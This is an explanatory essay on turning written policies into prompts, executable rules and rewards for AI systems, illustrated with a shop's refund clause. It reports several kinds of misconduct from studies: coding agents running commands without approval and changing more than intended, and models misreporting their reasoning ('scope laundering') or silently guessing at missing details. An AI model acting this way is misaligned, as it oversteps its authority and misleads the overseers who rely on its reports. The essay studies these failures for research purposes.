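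Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a related result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. Their agent maximises a stand-in reward minus a penalty for straying from a default policy. As long as the default policies are not all equally good, some stand-in and some strength of optimisation will beat the best uninformed policy, however little information the designer conveys. This only proves that a good stopping point exists. In the table we can find it at x = 5 because we can see y, which the text left out.

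With unlimited optimisation, Marklund and colleagues reach a conclusion close to that of "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes". They show that the information a safe objective must contain about the designer's preferences is at least

D / p

Here p is the highest average probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. D grows with the gap between acceptable performance and what an agent would achieve by maximising an arbitrary objective. Dividing by p makes the bound large because any given safe outcome will probably be unattainable, so the designer needs to list roughly 1/p alternatives.

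The result assumes that outcomes are good or bad independently of one another, so an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about the next. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes, and argue that the bound would still be impractically large. But the bound counts information from every source, including what the reader already knows, so a lot depends on how small K(V | R) is.

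A reader who knows the domain breaks a different assumption, that the objective depends only on what the text mentions. Someone who has worked in a shop knows that customers like to be treated well, and will count y without being told. A more cautious reader could leave unmentioned things as they are. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot holds every unmentioned attribute at its starting value, and the objective reflects the person's true utility at those values, then any gain in score is an equal gain in utility. Suppose two of the desk's ten hours are idle and it starts at (3, 5). The software can raise x to 5 while keeping y at 5, which raises utility from 2.71 to 3.22. But the software needs some idea of what the unmentioned attributes are before it can avoid changing them.

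Even an optimiser that doesn't know about a preference does limited damage if something else guarantees a high minimum of what the optimiser would neglect. If employment rules reserved two hours a day for customer care, the worst outcome would be (8, 2), with a utility of 2.77. The norms that stop a worker from breaking a vase limit damage in a similar way.

The owner can also rewrite the objective as things change. At (9, 1), the owner could start asking for care instead of speed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this gives steady improvement if the owner always names the attributes that currently matter most, the robot moves slowly relative to the owner's corrections, and the robot never wastes resources. If the robot can waste resources, it might destroy a great deal of y for a tiny gain in x, and the plan with the best worst-case outcome is to switch it off immediately.

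### What language models do unprompted

A language model is closer to the reader who knows the domain. In *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025), Yang, Shi and colleagues measured how much a model fills in when a developer leaves something out of a prompt. The final version, published in *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in July 2026, has the same main figures.

The researchers chose three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. For each task they drew up 20 requirements, such as warning travellers about the weather. Candidate requirements came from published prompts, hypothetical failures that GPT-4o generated, and mistakes that smaller models had made. Three human annotators then picked the important ones. Each test prompt stated ten of the 20 requirements and left out the other ten, rotating so that every requirement was stated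 equally often. A short program or a judge model checked each response against all 20. In a sample that the researchers checked by hand, the judge models' verdicts matched human judgments 95.6% of the time.

They tested Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, GPT-4o and o3-mini. These models are now old, and OpenAI scheduled o3-mini for shutdown in October 2026.

In 41.1% of cases where a prompt omitted a requirement, the model met it anyway, which Yang and colleagues define as at least 98% accuracy. The rate varied with the kind of requirement:

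| Unstated requirement | Met by default |
|---|---|
| All | 41.1% |
| Concerning format | 70.7% |
| Conditional | 22.9% |

Conditional requirements, like the weather warning, apply only to some inputs. Most of the shop's hidden preferences are conditional, since they concern courier damage, opened boxes or customers with a long history. The format requirements, such as opening with a summary, are common enough that developers have probably trained models to meet them.

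Leaving a requirement out of the prompt reduced models' compliance with it by 22.6 percentage points on average, and by as much as 93.1 points. Compliance also depended on what else was in the prompt, and varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt when the requirement was unstated as when it was stated. Developers do not seem to know which requirements they need to write, since models met 65.2% of the requirements taken from real prompts even when those requirements were left out.

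The 41.1% figure is probably too high for a particular shop. Yang and colleagues chose requirements that many developers would share and discarded overly specific ones, so an owner's unusual preferences would presumably be met less often. GPT-4o, one of the models tested, also helped draft the list.

### Newer measurements

None of the newer studies here repeats that experiment, so they can't show whether the 41.1% has risen. They do show that stronger models still miss many unstated preferences.

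*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 requests with unstated requirements that the model could discover by looking around a simulated device. For example, a model asked to "Delete old documents to free up space" shouldn't delete active projects or files with no backup. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the scenarios. But the researchers kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed, so 48.3% is not the success rate for everyday requests.

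In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), agents that search for documents and write reports did noticeably worse when a request omitted its scope or obscured a technical term. Omitting the user's preferences generally lowered scores less, and the effect was often not statistically significant. The scores measured whether a report covered the right points, so they may not reflect other things users would dislike.

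The results are worse when the agent acts. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, gave coding agents 69 kinds of maintenance task, such as deleting an old branch of a project, in 2,208 wordings. The agents ran commands without asking for approval. When they acted, they changed the wrong thing or more than they needed to in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, depending on the agent. The share of safe actions fell from 67.9% when the instruction named its target exactly to 8.6% when the reference was vaguest.

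An operator would nearly always want an agent to be more cautious on a live system that other people use, but wouldn't think to say so. The agents Ji and colleagues tested acted about as often when a mistake would spread to shared systems (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). The tests mostly used smaller models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, so the strongest models may do better.

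A model that follows complete instructions well may not handle ambiguous or incomplete ones well. In Huang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded most often of the five models when instructions were complete, but came fourth and fifth when something was ambiguous or missing. That order stayed the same in an estimate that credited models for asking questions. Huang and colleagues' agents, which finished the work while breaking unstated rules, closely resemble Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot.

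### How many outputs must someone inspect?

Developers usually find a missing requirement by reading outputs until one annoys them. Yang and colleagues worked out how long this takes. Suppose the requirement is relevant to a fraction r of inputs, the model violates it in a fraction v of those, and the developer notices a fraction n of the violations. Then one output exposes the gap with probability

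q = r × v × n

If the outputs are independent, the chance that N of them all fail to expose it is (1 − q)ᴺ. To find the gap with probability s, the developer needs (1 − q)ᴺ ≤ 1 − s. Taking logarithms, and reversing the inequality because log(1 − q) is negative, gives

N ≥ log(1 − s) / log(1 − q)

Suppose a requirement is relevant to 20% of inputs, violated in half of those cases, and always noticed when violated. The probability q that one output reveals it is 0.1, so a developer needs to read N = log 0.05 / log 0.9 = 28.4, rounded up to 29 outputs, for a 95% chance of finding it. That is manageable once, but less so after every change to the prompt or the model. With ten independent requirements like this, 29 outputs would reveal all ten only about 60% of the time.

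Gaps that affect only rare cases are much harder to find. If one return in a thousand involves a dispute about courier damage and the software mishandles half of them, the owner needs to read about 5,990 decisions, which is more than a year's worth for a shop with 5,000 returns a year. Improving the model also makes the gap harder to find. If the model in the 20% example violated the requirement only 5% of the time, N would rise from 29 to 299. The owner could rely on the model's good guess for a long time without knowing it was a guess.

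The formula also treats the probability of noticing, n, as fixed. An owner who has never thought about opened toasters may read a decision about one and see nothing wrong. In that case n is close to zero, and more reading won't help much.

### The cost of specifying everything

Writing down every requirement anyone can think of would leave fewer preferences unstated, but models can follow requirements less reliably when a prompt contains many of them. Yang and colleagues found that models followed a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 in the prompt, average accuracy fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama-3.3.

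Some requirements conflicted. For example, making a product description easy to skim clashed with other formatting rules. Often, though, the model failed to meet a requirement even when there was no obvious conflict. GPT-4o's compliance with a request to use analogies and examples fell by 81.3 points. If a shop adds a clause about courier damage, the model may therefore follow the clause about loyal customers less reliably.

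Newer models have the same problem when given more rules. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on prompts with 10 to 160 simple rules, such as word counts and required words. By 80 rules, no model produced a single response that obeyed all of them, whichever format the rules were in. This is a harsh test, because even a model that obeyed each rule 95% of the time, independently, would obey all 80 in fewer than 2% of responses. The result therefore means that anyone who writes a long prompt should expect the model to break at least one rule, not that models ignore most of the prompt.

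*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes a 2025 benchmark in which 20 models had to include up to 500 given words in a business report. When given 500 words, the best model included 68% of them, and most errors were omissions. Measured compliance also depends on how researchers check it. In another study Kutomanov reviews, a judge model counted 65.7% of responses as obeying all ten of their instructions, while a program counted 21.3%.

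Yang and colleagues' alternative is to choose what to state. They started from prompts with 19 requirements for Llama-3.3 and tried two existing tools that rewrite prompts automatically. These helped on two tasks and slightly hurt on the third, perhaps because neither received feedback on individual requirements. So the researchers built two optimisers that did:

- One rewrites the whole prompt repeatedly and scores each version by its average compliance with *all* the requirements, whether or not the prompt still states them. The resulting prompts tended to group related requirements and put them in a more logical order.
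- The other keeps the wording and treats each requirement as a switch that is on or off. There are more than half a million combinations of 19 switches, so it uses earlier results to guess which combination to try next (a method called Bayesian optimisation). It can drop requirements that the model meets anyway or that distract it from others.

Rewriting raised accuracy by 5.8 points over stating everything, and switching raised it by 3.8 points. Switching also made prompts 41–45% shorter. The gains were uneven, with travel advice improving by less than one point, and even the best average accuracies were between 81% and 92%.

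Both methods need a list of requirements and a reliable test for each one. An owner can use them to decide which known preferences to leave out of the prompt, but not to find a preference that nobody has listed.

### Why a correct guess is fragile

Leaving out a requirement that the model already meets is sensible as long as the model stays the same. Yang and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3. Accuracy on unstated requirements fell by more than 20 points in 5.9% of the comparisons between versions, almost twice the rate for stated requirements. Between the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o, responses became 48% less likely to be easy to skim, although no developer had asked for this change.

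Developers can't always keep the old version, because providers retire models on their own schedules. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, studied thousands of public code changes that replaced retired models and estimated that 82% came after the shutdown date. Only 8% of the changes modified a prompt, and 4.5% mentioned a suite of tests. The last two figures are rough, since human reviewers judged only 62% of a sample to be genuine replacements. Still, most developers seem to have changed little besides the model's name.

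Overall test scores may not reveal what changed when one model replaces another. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) compared successive commercial models on individual test cases. On an instruction-following benchmark, the latest model scored 3.9 points lower than its predecessor under strict scoring, but only 0.04 points lower under looser scoring.

Models rarely say when they are guessing at a missing detail. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models gave 471 answers to questions that lacked a necessary detail, such as which person or place the question was about. Only 27 of the answers (5.7%) stated an assumption or noted the gap, and 52.0% of the 471 were wrong. Asking a model repeatedly doesn't reliably expose a guess either, because its answers often agree. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026), each model wrote ten programs for each of a set of programming tasks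 with missing details. All ten programs behaved identically on 50.3% to 73.0% of the tasks, depending on the model and benchmark.

Suppose the shop's current model requires a photograph before it refunds a cracked lamp. The owner likes this but has never written it down, and may never have noticed it. The next model might refund every cracked lamp on request. This would break no rule in the policy and cause no test to fail, so the owner would probably find out from the accounts. Writing the preference down would not guarantee that the model followed it, as the results for long prompts show, but it would give someone a rule to test. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend tracking every known requirement, including those left out of the prompt, and testing them whenever the prompt or the model changes. For the shop, that means keeping a cracked lamp among the test cases even while the model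 handles it correctly.

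## How is a text translated into rules a machine can execute?

A shop can write its returns policy as code instead of relying on a model's guesses. The cutoff for "promptly" becomes a number in a file, which the owner can read, test and change. Lawyers and programmers have tried this for decades. Marek Sergot and colleagues published the British Nationality Act as a logic program in 1986. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) lists several later languages for the purpose, including Catala, Stipula (for contracts) and L4. Experts used to do the translation by hand, but language models now do much of it.

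### From sentences to running code

*Prose2Policy (P2P)* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) describes a system for translating access-control policies, which state who may do what with which data. The system keeps the steps of the translation separate, which makes them easy to follow.

1. Split the text into single rules. A sentence that lets nurses read prescriptions but not change them becomes two rules, and nouns replace the pronouns.
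2. Extract the parts of each rule. Prose2Policy looks for a decision (allow or deny), a subject, an action, a resource, a condition and a purpose. It has no slot for an exception, which has to become a condition or a rule of its own.
3. Match the words to data fields. The organization supplies a list of valid values. If the system can't identify the subject, action or resource, it stops and tells an administrator what is missing.
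4. Generate the code. The output is in Rego, the language of Open Policy Agent, a program that other software consults before allowing a request.
5. Test the code. The system compiles it, then tries requests that it should allow and requests that it should deny.
6. Execute it. When a real request arrives, Open Policy Agent looks up the facts and returns a decision.

Meaning can be lost early in this process. *SoK* (Jayasundara, Arachchilage and Russello, 2023), a review of 49 publications on access-control tools, gives the example of a form with slots for only a subject, an action and a target. An administrator wants to let Bob use a computer only between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. The form has nowhere to put the hours, so the administrator may leave them out, which would give Bob access at all times.

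The choice of data fields can also change a rule. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a musician who lets band members download her new album. If the data only gives each user a role, such as "band member", then members of *any* band can download it. The rule works only if the data also links the album to her band and the band to its members. Later checks can't catch this mistake, because they all use the same fields. If a shop's database records only the date of sale, no rule can count the days from delivery.

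### The refund clause as code

Here is one way to encode the clause, in simplified notation. The comments mark everything that the encoder had to invent.

```
DEFAULT    refuse                       # invented

RULE       refund
  if       days_since_sale <= 14        # invented: 14, and counting from the sale
  and      undamaged_on_arrival         # invented: "on arrival"
  and      not box_opened               # invented

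EXCEPTION  refund
  if       years_as_customer >= 5       # invented: 5, and measuring loyalty in years
  and      days_since_sale <= 30        # invented
  and      undamaged_on_arrival         # invented: no generosity about damage
```

This program refuses to refund the unopened kettle on day 20 unless the buyer has been a customer for five years. It refunds the ten-year customer's opened toaster if the customer returns it within 30 days. It refuses to refund the cracked lamp no matter who cracked it.

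The numbers are obviously invented, but other choices matter as much. `undamaged_on_arrival` treats "return" as getting the goods back to the shop, so the customer bears the cost if the courier damages them. The exception turns "be generous" into a longer deadline and acceptance of opened boxes, although the owner might have meant vouchers. The default assumes that the first sentence of the clause lists the *only* customers who get refunds.

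AutoCedar, which writes policies in the access-control language Cedar, is designed to catch that last assumption. If a text doesn't say whether its list of permitted cases is complete, the system asks a reviewer before it writes any policy. It then sets a "floor", the requests the policy must allow, and a "ceiling", the most it may allow. The policy can allow or deny anything in between. An unopened kettle returned the next day is in the floor, but an opened toaster is outside the ceiling only if the owner confirms that the list is complete. The reviewer can also be another language model, and then the answer is still a guess.

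### What different target languages can express

Access-control code suits yes-or-no questions, while two other systems use languages with different strengths. In *Executable Governance for AI*, Datla, Vurity and colleagues (2025) turn policy documents into compact records with fixed fields and optional test examples. In *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026) use answer set programming, a kind of logic programming in which a new exception can overturn an earlier conclusion.

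| | Prose2Policy | Executable Governance for AI | Policy-as-logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of a rule | Allow or deny a request | A record with fields for scope, conditions, exceptions and requirement | Facts, rules and defaults |
| Exceptions | A condition or another rule | A separate field | Part of the logic |
| "Promptly" | Needs a testable condition | Can stay in English | Needs a number or a true-or-false fact |
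| Result | A decision | A rule for other software to enforce | One or more permitted outcomes |

Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy tried Prose2Policy on 485 access-control statements. It accepted 389 as clear policies and produced valid Rego for 371 of them. They report a 95.3% success rate, which counts only the accepted statements; the rate for all 485 is 76.5%. Of the 371 policies, 82.2% passed a test where they should allow a request, and 98.9% passed a test where they should deny one. The second figure means less because the generated code denies requests by default, so a policy that never allowed anything would pass every deny test. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy attribute most failures on the allow tests to the generated tests rather than the Rego.

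The records in *Executable Governance for AI* are less executable than the title suggests, because their conditions, exceptions and requirements are ordinary English strings. The word "promptly" could pass through the whole pipeline unchanged, and an engineer or a judge model would have to interpret it later. This avoids inventing a number too early, but the record alone doesn't determine what happens to the kettle.

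Datla and colleagues extracted 427 distinct rules from sources including the EU AI Act and HIPAA, the American health-privacy rules. A language model judged 58.8% of the extracted rules to be testable, from 33.3% for the AI Act to 85.7% for HIPAA. Depending on the document, the system found a rule in 55% to 76% of the passages where human annotators had found one. The contents of the rules' fields matched less well. Their average similarity to the annotators' versions was between 0.24 and 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, which Datla and colleagues call a close match. That seems generous. Recurring errors included dropping qualifiers and confusing "may", "should" and "shall".

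Even so, the rules changed behaviour in a small trial. Datla and colleagues added three HIPAA rules to an assistant and gave it 60 prompts, many designed to provoke violations. The share of responses that a judge model classified as violations fell from 34% to 5%.

Answer set programming handles defaults more naturally. This line refuses a return unless the program can show that it should be refunded:

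```
refuse(X) :- return(X), not refund(X).
```

Suppose the program is given only the fact that somebody has returned an opened toaster. It derives that the shop should refuse the return. If we then add the fact that the buyer has ten years of purchases, the exception applies and the program no longer derives a refusal. Ordinary logic can't withdraw a conclusion this way, because whatever follows from a set of premises still follows when you add more.

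Nair and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 translate each policy into such a program once. For each query, a smaller model then extracted only the facts, such as the weight of a bag, and a solver computed the answer. They compared this with giving the smaller models the whole policy as text. The ranges below cover four models.

| Task | Accuracy with policy as text | Accuracy with policy as logic |
|---|---|---|
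| Airline baggage fees | 1–38% | 61–100% |
| Income tax | 0–10% | 31% |
| Basketball salary rules | 12–39% | 36–50% |
| Workplace conduct | 95–96% | 93–97% |

The gain is large where the rules involve arithmetic and many interacting conditions, but it disappears for workplace conduct, where the rules are simple and the hard part is judging what somebody did. By the same logic, code should help the shop more with counting days than with deciding what counts as good condition. All four models were fairly small, so the strongest current models might do better with the text alone.

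The tax result shows another weakness. All four models scored 31% overall and had identical scores at each level of difficulty, which suggests that the fault was in the program they shared. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that some of their translations had gaps, and a solver applies an incomplete rule the same way every time. A solver also produces wrong answers when it is given wrong facts. When one model copied $29,314 as $29,114, the final tax figure was off by $1,956.

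The airline's policy also didn't specify which of several bags travels free, so 94 of the 300 queries had two or three permitted answers. Nair and colleagues added an instruction to choose the cheapest. Passengers would probably want this, but it isn't in the airline's text.

### Languages for statutes

Statutes typically give a general rule first and list the exceptions later, sometimes after several pages. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) presents a programming language of the same name designed around this pattern. The paper's main example is section 121 of the US tax code, which lets people who sell their home exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from taxable income. A later paragraph raises this limit to $500,000 for certain married couples. In most programming languages, the programmer would have to reorder the rules to check the special case first. Catala lets the code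 follow the order of the statute, so a lawyer can compare the two paragraph by paragraph.

Catala uses prioritised default logic. Each default has a precondition, a set of exceptions that can block it and a conclusion. When several defaults could apply, an ordering determines which one does. The shop could use this ordering to give generosity to loyal customers priority over the normal deadline.

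Catala doesn't supply missing meanings. It measures durations in days, so someone encoding the phrase "two years" has to decide how to interpret it. Such close work can also uncover errors. While encoding French family benefits, Merigoux and colleagues found a bug in the official implementation.

Language models can now write some Catala. *Closing the Loop* (2026) cites an experiment in which 88.8% of the code that GPT-4.1 generated for French tax law was syntactically valid. This means only that the code followed Catala's grammar, which is much easier than calculating the tax correctly.

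### How to check that the code matches the text

Compilation catches malformed code and references to fields that don't exist. Some checkers, such as the one in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026), also look for contradictory and vacuous rules. But a rule can compile and still misstate the specification, for example by setting a refund deadline of 140 days instead of 14.

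Vatsa and colleagues measured how often generated code had the right meaning, counting two policies as equivalent if both permit the same requests. A solver can verify this without trying the requests one by one. On 200 tasks with known correct answers, a model writing Cedar directly produced a policy equivalent to the correct one 66% of the time, compared with 89% for AutoCedar using the same model. In a separate test with requirements from healthcare, education and conference management, the direct method's data fields could represent 253 of 316 requests, but its policy decided only 109 of those correctly. AutoCedar decided 268 of 270 requests correctly.

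Generated tests catch code that does something its writer didn't intend, but they are less useful when the same misunderstanding produced both the code and the tests. Prose2Policy derives its tests from the parts it extracted in step 2. If that step drops the words "with a manager's approval", no test will check for approval. For this reason, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy plan to generate the tests separately.

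Another method translates the code back into prose. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, used a language model to turn a rule into logic, describe the logic in English and turn that description back into logic. A solver then checked whether the two formulas were equivalent. They tried this on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. Before any repairs, 45% to 67% passed, depending on the model and the area of law. When Claude Opus 4.6 identified the faulty step and the translation was redone from there, 85% to 95% passed.

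A rule can pass the check even if the first translation is wrong. If that translation drops "in good condition", the English description and the second formula will omit it too, and the check will pass. An invented deadline of 14 days should pass in the same way. Amrollahi and colleagues also compared the original rules with the English descriptions, using a separate model that judges whether one text implies another. It flagged about 16% of the rules that had passed, although it is error-prone on legal text. Exception clauses were a recurring source of failure because the English description sometimes restated an exception as a positive rule, which the second translation then encoded with the opposite meaning.

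Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, compare the description with the original text directly. Their system, Monty, formalizes assertions, which are statements about what a piece of software should do, such as "the value at the index after insertion will be the inserted element". Monty works as follows:

- A language model writes five candidate formalizations.
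- The model describes each candidate in English, and a judge model checks whether every clause in the original appears in the description and vice versa. It repeats this eight times and averages the scores.
- A test generator runs the software on many inputs to see whether each candidate holds.
- If a good candidate that holds and a good candidate that fails both remain, Monty finds a concrete case where they differ and asks the user about it.

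The second half of the clause comparison checks the code for anything the text didn't contain, so in principle it could flag the 14 days.

Liu and colleagues tested Monty on 541 assertions about 22 Java classes. On the main set of 416, the first answer from OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-oss was right 85.3% of the time, and 92.8% of the answers that Monty returned were right. The gain was smaller with a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, which rose from 90.6% to 92.6% on a subset of 96. On assertions that the researchers had deliberately made false, only 61.3% of Monty's answers with GPT-oss were right. The models seem to produce assertions that are true of the software even when the sentence says something else, which is a problem in a tool for finding bugs.

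These tests are easier than the shop's problem in two ways. First, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote most of the English sentences from existing formal assertions, so each of those sentences had a correct translation to recover. Second, a program that had the correct answer stood in for the user, whereas the shop owner might not have an answer ready about a refund on day 20.

### Comparing code with what people did

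All these checks compare the code with a person's or a model's reading of the text. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, November 2026) compares it with real outcomes instead. Korean law gives benefits to small and medium-sized businesses, and listed companies state in their annual reports whether they qualify. Bae encoded the legal definition by hand and checked it against 10,901 of these statements, each covering one firm in one year. The code's results matched 89.1% of them.

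The records also provide evidence on how to read a disputed provision. When the definition changed, a transitional rule let firms that had qualified before keep their status until March 2018. Under the same rule, these firms do not count as small businesses for the law's separate three-year grace period. This could exclude a firm from the grace period only while the transitional rule protects it, or permanently. The two readings give different answers for 189 of the statements. The firms' own reports matched the permanent exclusion in 130 of these cases and the temporary one in 59.

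Bae then asked language models to write the rules. When Gemini 3.8 Flash received exactly the relevant provisions, its code agreed with Bae's encoding 98.9% of the time but with the companies' statements only 89.0% of the time. Grading against Bae's encoding alone would have made the code look nearly perfect. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because code that matches Bae's encoding also reproduces its mistakes.

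Some of the remaining disagreements aren't misreadings of the law. In a sample of 60 that Bae examined, about a third appeared to come from ownership requirements that the encoding had left out. The company reports, which are the firms' own assessments, can also be wrong. Nearly all the firms that seemed to follow the first reading of the transitional rule had just repeated their earlier wording. If most firms misunderstood a provision in the same way, code with the same mistake would score better on this check. The check also requires records of past decisions, which a shop with a new policy doesn't have.

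### Does formalization remove interpretation?

Once a policy is in code, the same facts always produce the same result, but *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that formalization does not remove the need for interpretation.

Wang and colleagues took 400 examples from a collection of real non-disclosure agreements. Each example pairs a passage P with a statement H, and had already been labelled by whether P supports H, contradicts it or does neither. They relabelled the examples by strict logic. Under this standard, P supports H only if P and not-H can't both be true, and contradicts H only if P and H can't both be true. Everything else is neutral.

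The relabelling changed 109 labels, 89 of them to neutral. So in roughly a fifth of the examples, a conclusion that the original annotators had accepted did not strictly follow from the text. The exact share is uncertain because the paper's label totals add up to 500 instead of 400. In one example, a contract limits the use of information to the purpose for which a party disclosed it. A lawyer would naturally infer that the recipient can't use it for purposes outside the agreement. That follows only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure, and the passage doesn't say that it does.

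Some of the new labels are debatable. One passage covers all information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed", yet Wang and colleagues decided that this doesn't strictly include spoken information. Two annotators agreed on 81% of labels, and their disagreements were mostly about whether a conclusion followed or needed another assumption. The figure of one fifth is therefore uncertain, but the disagreements support the main point, because even people trained in formal reasoning couldn't always agree on what the text alone established.

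Wang and colleagues then tested five language models on an expanded set of 610 examples. The models translated the text into logic and either worked out the answer themselves or let a solver do it. Every model scored higher when it worked out the answer itself. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 the figures were 83.0% and 74.5%. But a higher score didn't mean that the model had followed the logic. The researchers describe three kinds of failure:

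- In "scope laundering", a model presents its answer as the result of formal reasoning, but running the solver gives a different answer. This happened in 15.3% of cases for GPT-OSS-120B and 52.5% for Qwen2.5-72B, or 28.6% for Qwen without the cases where its code was unusable.
- In "implicit constraint blindness", the formula contains a constraint that settles the question and the solver finds it, but the model overlooks it. The rates ranged from 0.7% to 4.4%.
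- In program synthesis failures, the model writes faulty code for the solver. After three attempts at repair, none of Claude's code was still invalid, compared with 28.7% for Llama 3.1 8B.

The models also added their own assumptions to the translations, and a solver applies these just as it applies the real terms. Given a clause about returning materials on request, one model added rules about permissions and about obligations that outlast the contract, neither of which the clause mentioned.

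Formalizing a text moves its interpretation to the moment when somebody writes the code. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) says that every encoding of a law is an interpretation, and that only a court can give an authoritative one, and only for the provisions that come before it. The need to interpret is one reason experienced coders who encode the same provisions separately can end up with different rules.

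Defenders of formalization mostly accept this and see it as an advantage. The idea that turning a statute into code exposes hidden imprecision goes back to the British Nationality Act program, according to *One Vote, Several Parliaments* (2026), a study of Italy's electoral law. Coding the refund clause showed that "promptly" sets no deadline. Merigoux and colleagues likewise found that encoding statutes led lawyers and programmers to discuss what the legislature had intended. Wang and colleagues suggest using the solver to find the smallest set of missing assumptions that would settle a question, and asking a lawyer whether to accept them. The lawyer would then answer one or two precise questions instead of checking a whole contract.

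This reply is convincing only if people can see which parts of the code are interpretations. A customer who never sees the code can't contest it. Without its comments, the refund program contains the number 14 but no sign that the encoder made it up. AutoCedar partly addresses this by linking every approved condition to the sentence it came from. Reviewers also need to understand what they are reading. In a user study in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025), a tool that gave checked, plain-language summaries of what a policy permits raised reviewers' accuracy from 39% to 93% on the hardest part of the task.

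Some choices may be better left out of the code. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that lawmakers sometimes choose words such as "reasonable" and "good faith" because they leave room for context. If the owner wrote "be generous" so that staff could use their judgment, then a five-year threshold gets the policy wrong, even if it is clearly documented. One compromise is to encode only the definite parts, as *Machina Pauliana* (2026) does for a rule of Dutch insolvency law. Its human-written Catala program handles the rule's structure, and a language model interprets the open-ended terms with the help of past judgments. The shop could fix the deadline in code and let a person decide each time whether an opened toaster is in good condition.

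## How is a text turned into a reward for a learning system?

A rule can require the shop's software to refund a kettle on day 10 without putting a value on the customer's goodwill. A reward function has to include that value, because a learning system compares outcomes by their scores and will sometimes have to weigh the cost of a refund against the goodwill lost by refusing one.

Suppose a ten-year customer brings back an opened £40 toaster, and a refusal would drive that customer away with probability 0.3. If the customer's future business is worth V, a refund makes financial sense when

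0.3 × V > 40

which means when V is above about £133. The refund clause gives no figure for V. "Be generous" suggests that the owner would sometimes pay more than this calculation justifies, but not how much more.

Many reward functions are weighted sums, such as w₁ × (money kept) + w₂ × (goodwill). If the text doesn't give the weights, they have to come from somewhere else. Leaving goodwill out sets w₂ to zero, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem describes how a strong optimiser then treats goodwill.

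There are three main ways to turn a text into a reward. A language model can score behaviour directly, it can write a program to score it, or the system can treat the text as evidence about a reward that nobody has written down.

### Scoring behaviour against the text

Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Design with Language Models*, used GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, in place of a reward function. Their method works as follows:

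1. The user describes the behaviour they want, or gives a few examples of it.
2. The learner acts, and a small program turns what happened into text.
3. GPT-3 receives a description of the task, the user's words and the text of what happened, and answers whether the behaviour fits.
4. Another small program converts "yes" to 1 and "no" to 0. The learner adjusts itself to earn more 1s, and the process repeats from step 2.

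In one experiment, the learner had to negotiate over how to divide books, hats and balls in a given style, such as "stubborn" or "versatile". The prompt to GPT-3 contained three example negotiations per style, each with a short explanation. Negotiators trained on GPT-3's reward showed the right style 80% of the time, compared with 84% for those trained on the true reward and 33% for those trained on a conventional reward model that learned from the same three examples.

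These rewards are binary, which Kwon and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. The stubborn negotiators reached a deal in 82% of negotiations and the push-overs in all of them. When talks failed, both sides got nothing. A user who asks for stubbornness hasn't said how many lost deals they would accept to get it, and a yes-or-no question about style doesn't cover that tradeoff.

Developers now often use a rubric instead, which is a checklist of criteria with weights. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a model this way on medical and science questions. A language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each question, using a reference answer as a guide, and labelled each criterion Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. The model in training wrote 16 answers to the question, and a judge model scored them. In one version the reward was

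r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 otherwise, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. Training then made the better-scoring answers more likely. Constitution-based training is a relative of this method that uses one set of principles for every prompt.

The weights set the trade-offs between criteria. Gunjal and colleagues set them by hand to 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for avoiding a Pitfall. Suppose the shop's rubric has three criteria: applying the refund deadline correctly (Essential), treating loyal customers generously (Important) and thanking the customer (Optional). A reply that gets only the deadline right scores 1.0/2.0 = 0.5. A reply that gets the deadline wrong but is generous and thanks the customer also scores (0.7 + 0.3)/2.0 = 0.5, a trade-off the owner probably never agreed to.

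Another version, which did better overall, gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for a single rating from 1 to 10, leaving the judge to weigh the criteria against each other. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that physicians wrote rubrics for, a model trained this way scored 35.9%, compared with 23.9% for one trained on ratings without a rubric. GPT-4o-mini both assigned the rewards in training and graded the test, so part of the gain may come from learning to produce answers that this model scores highly.

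### What learners do with an incomplete rubric

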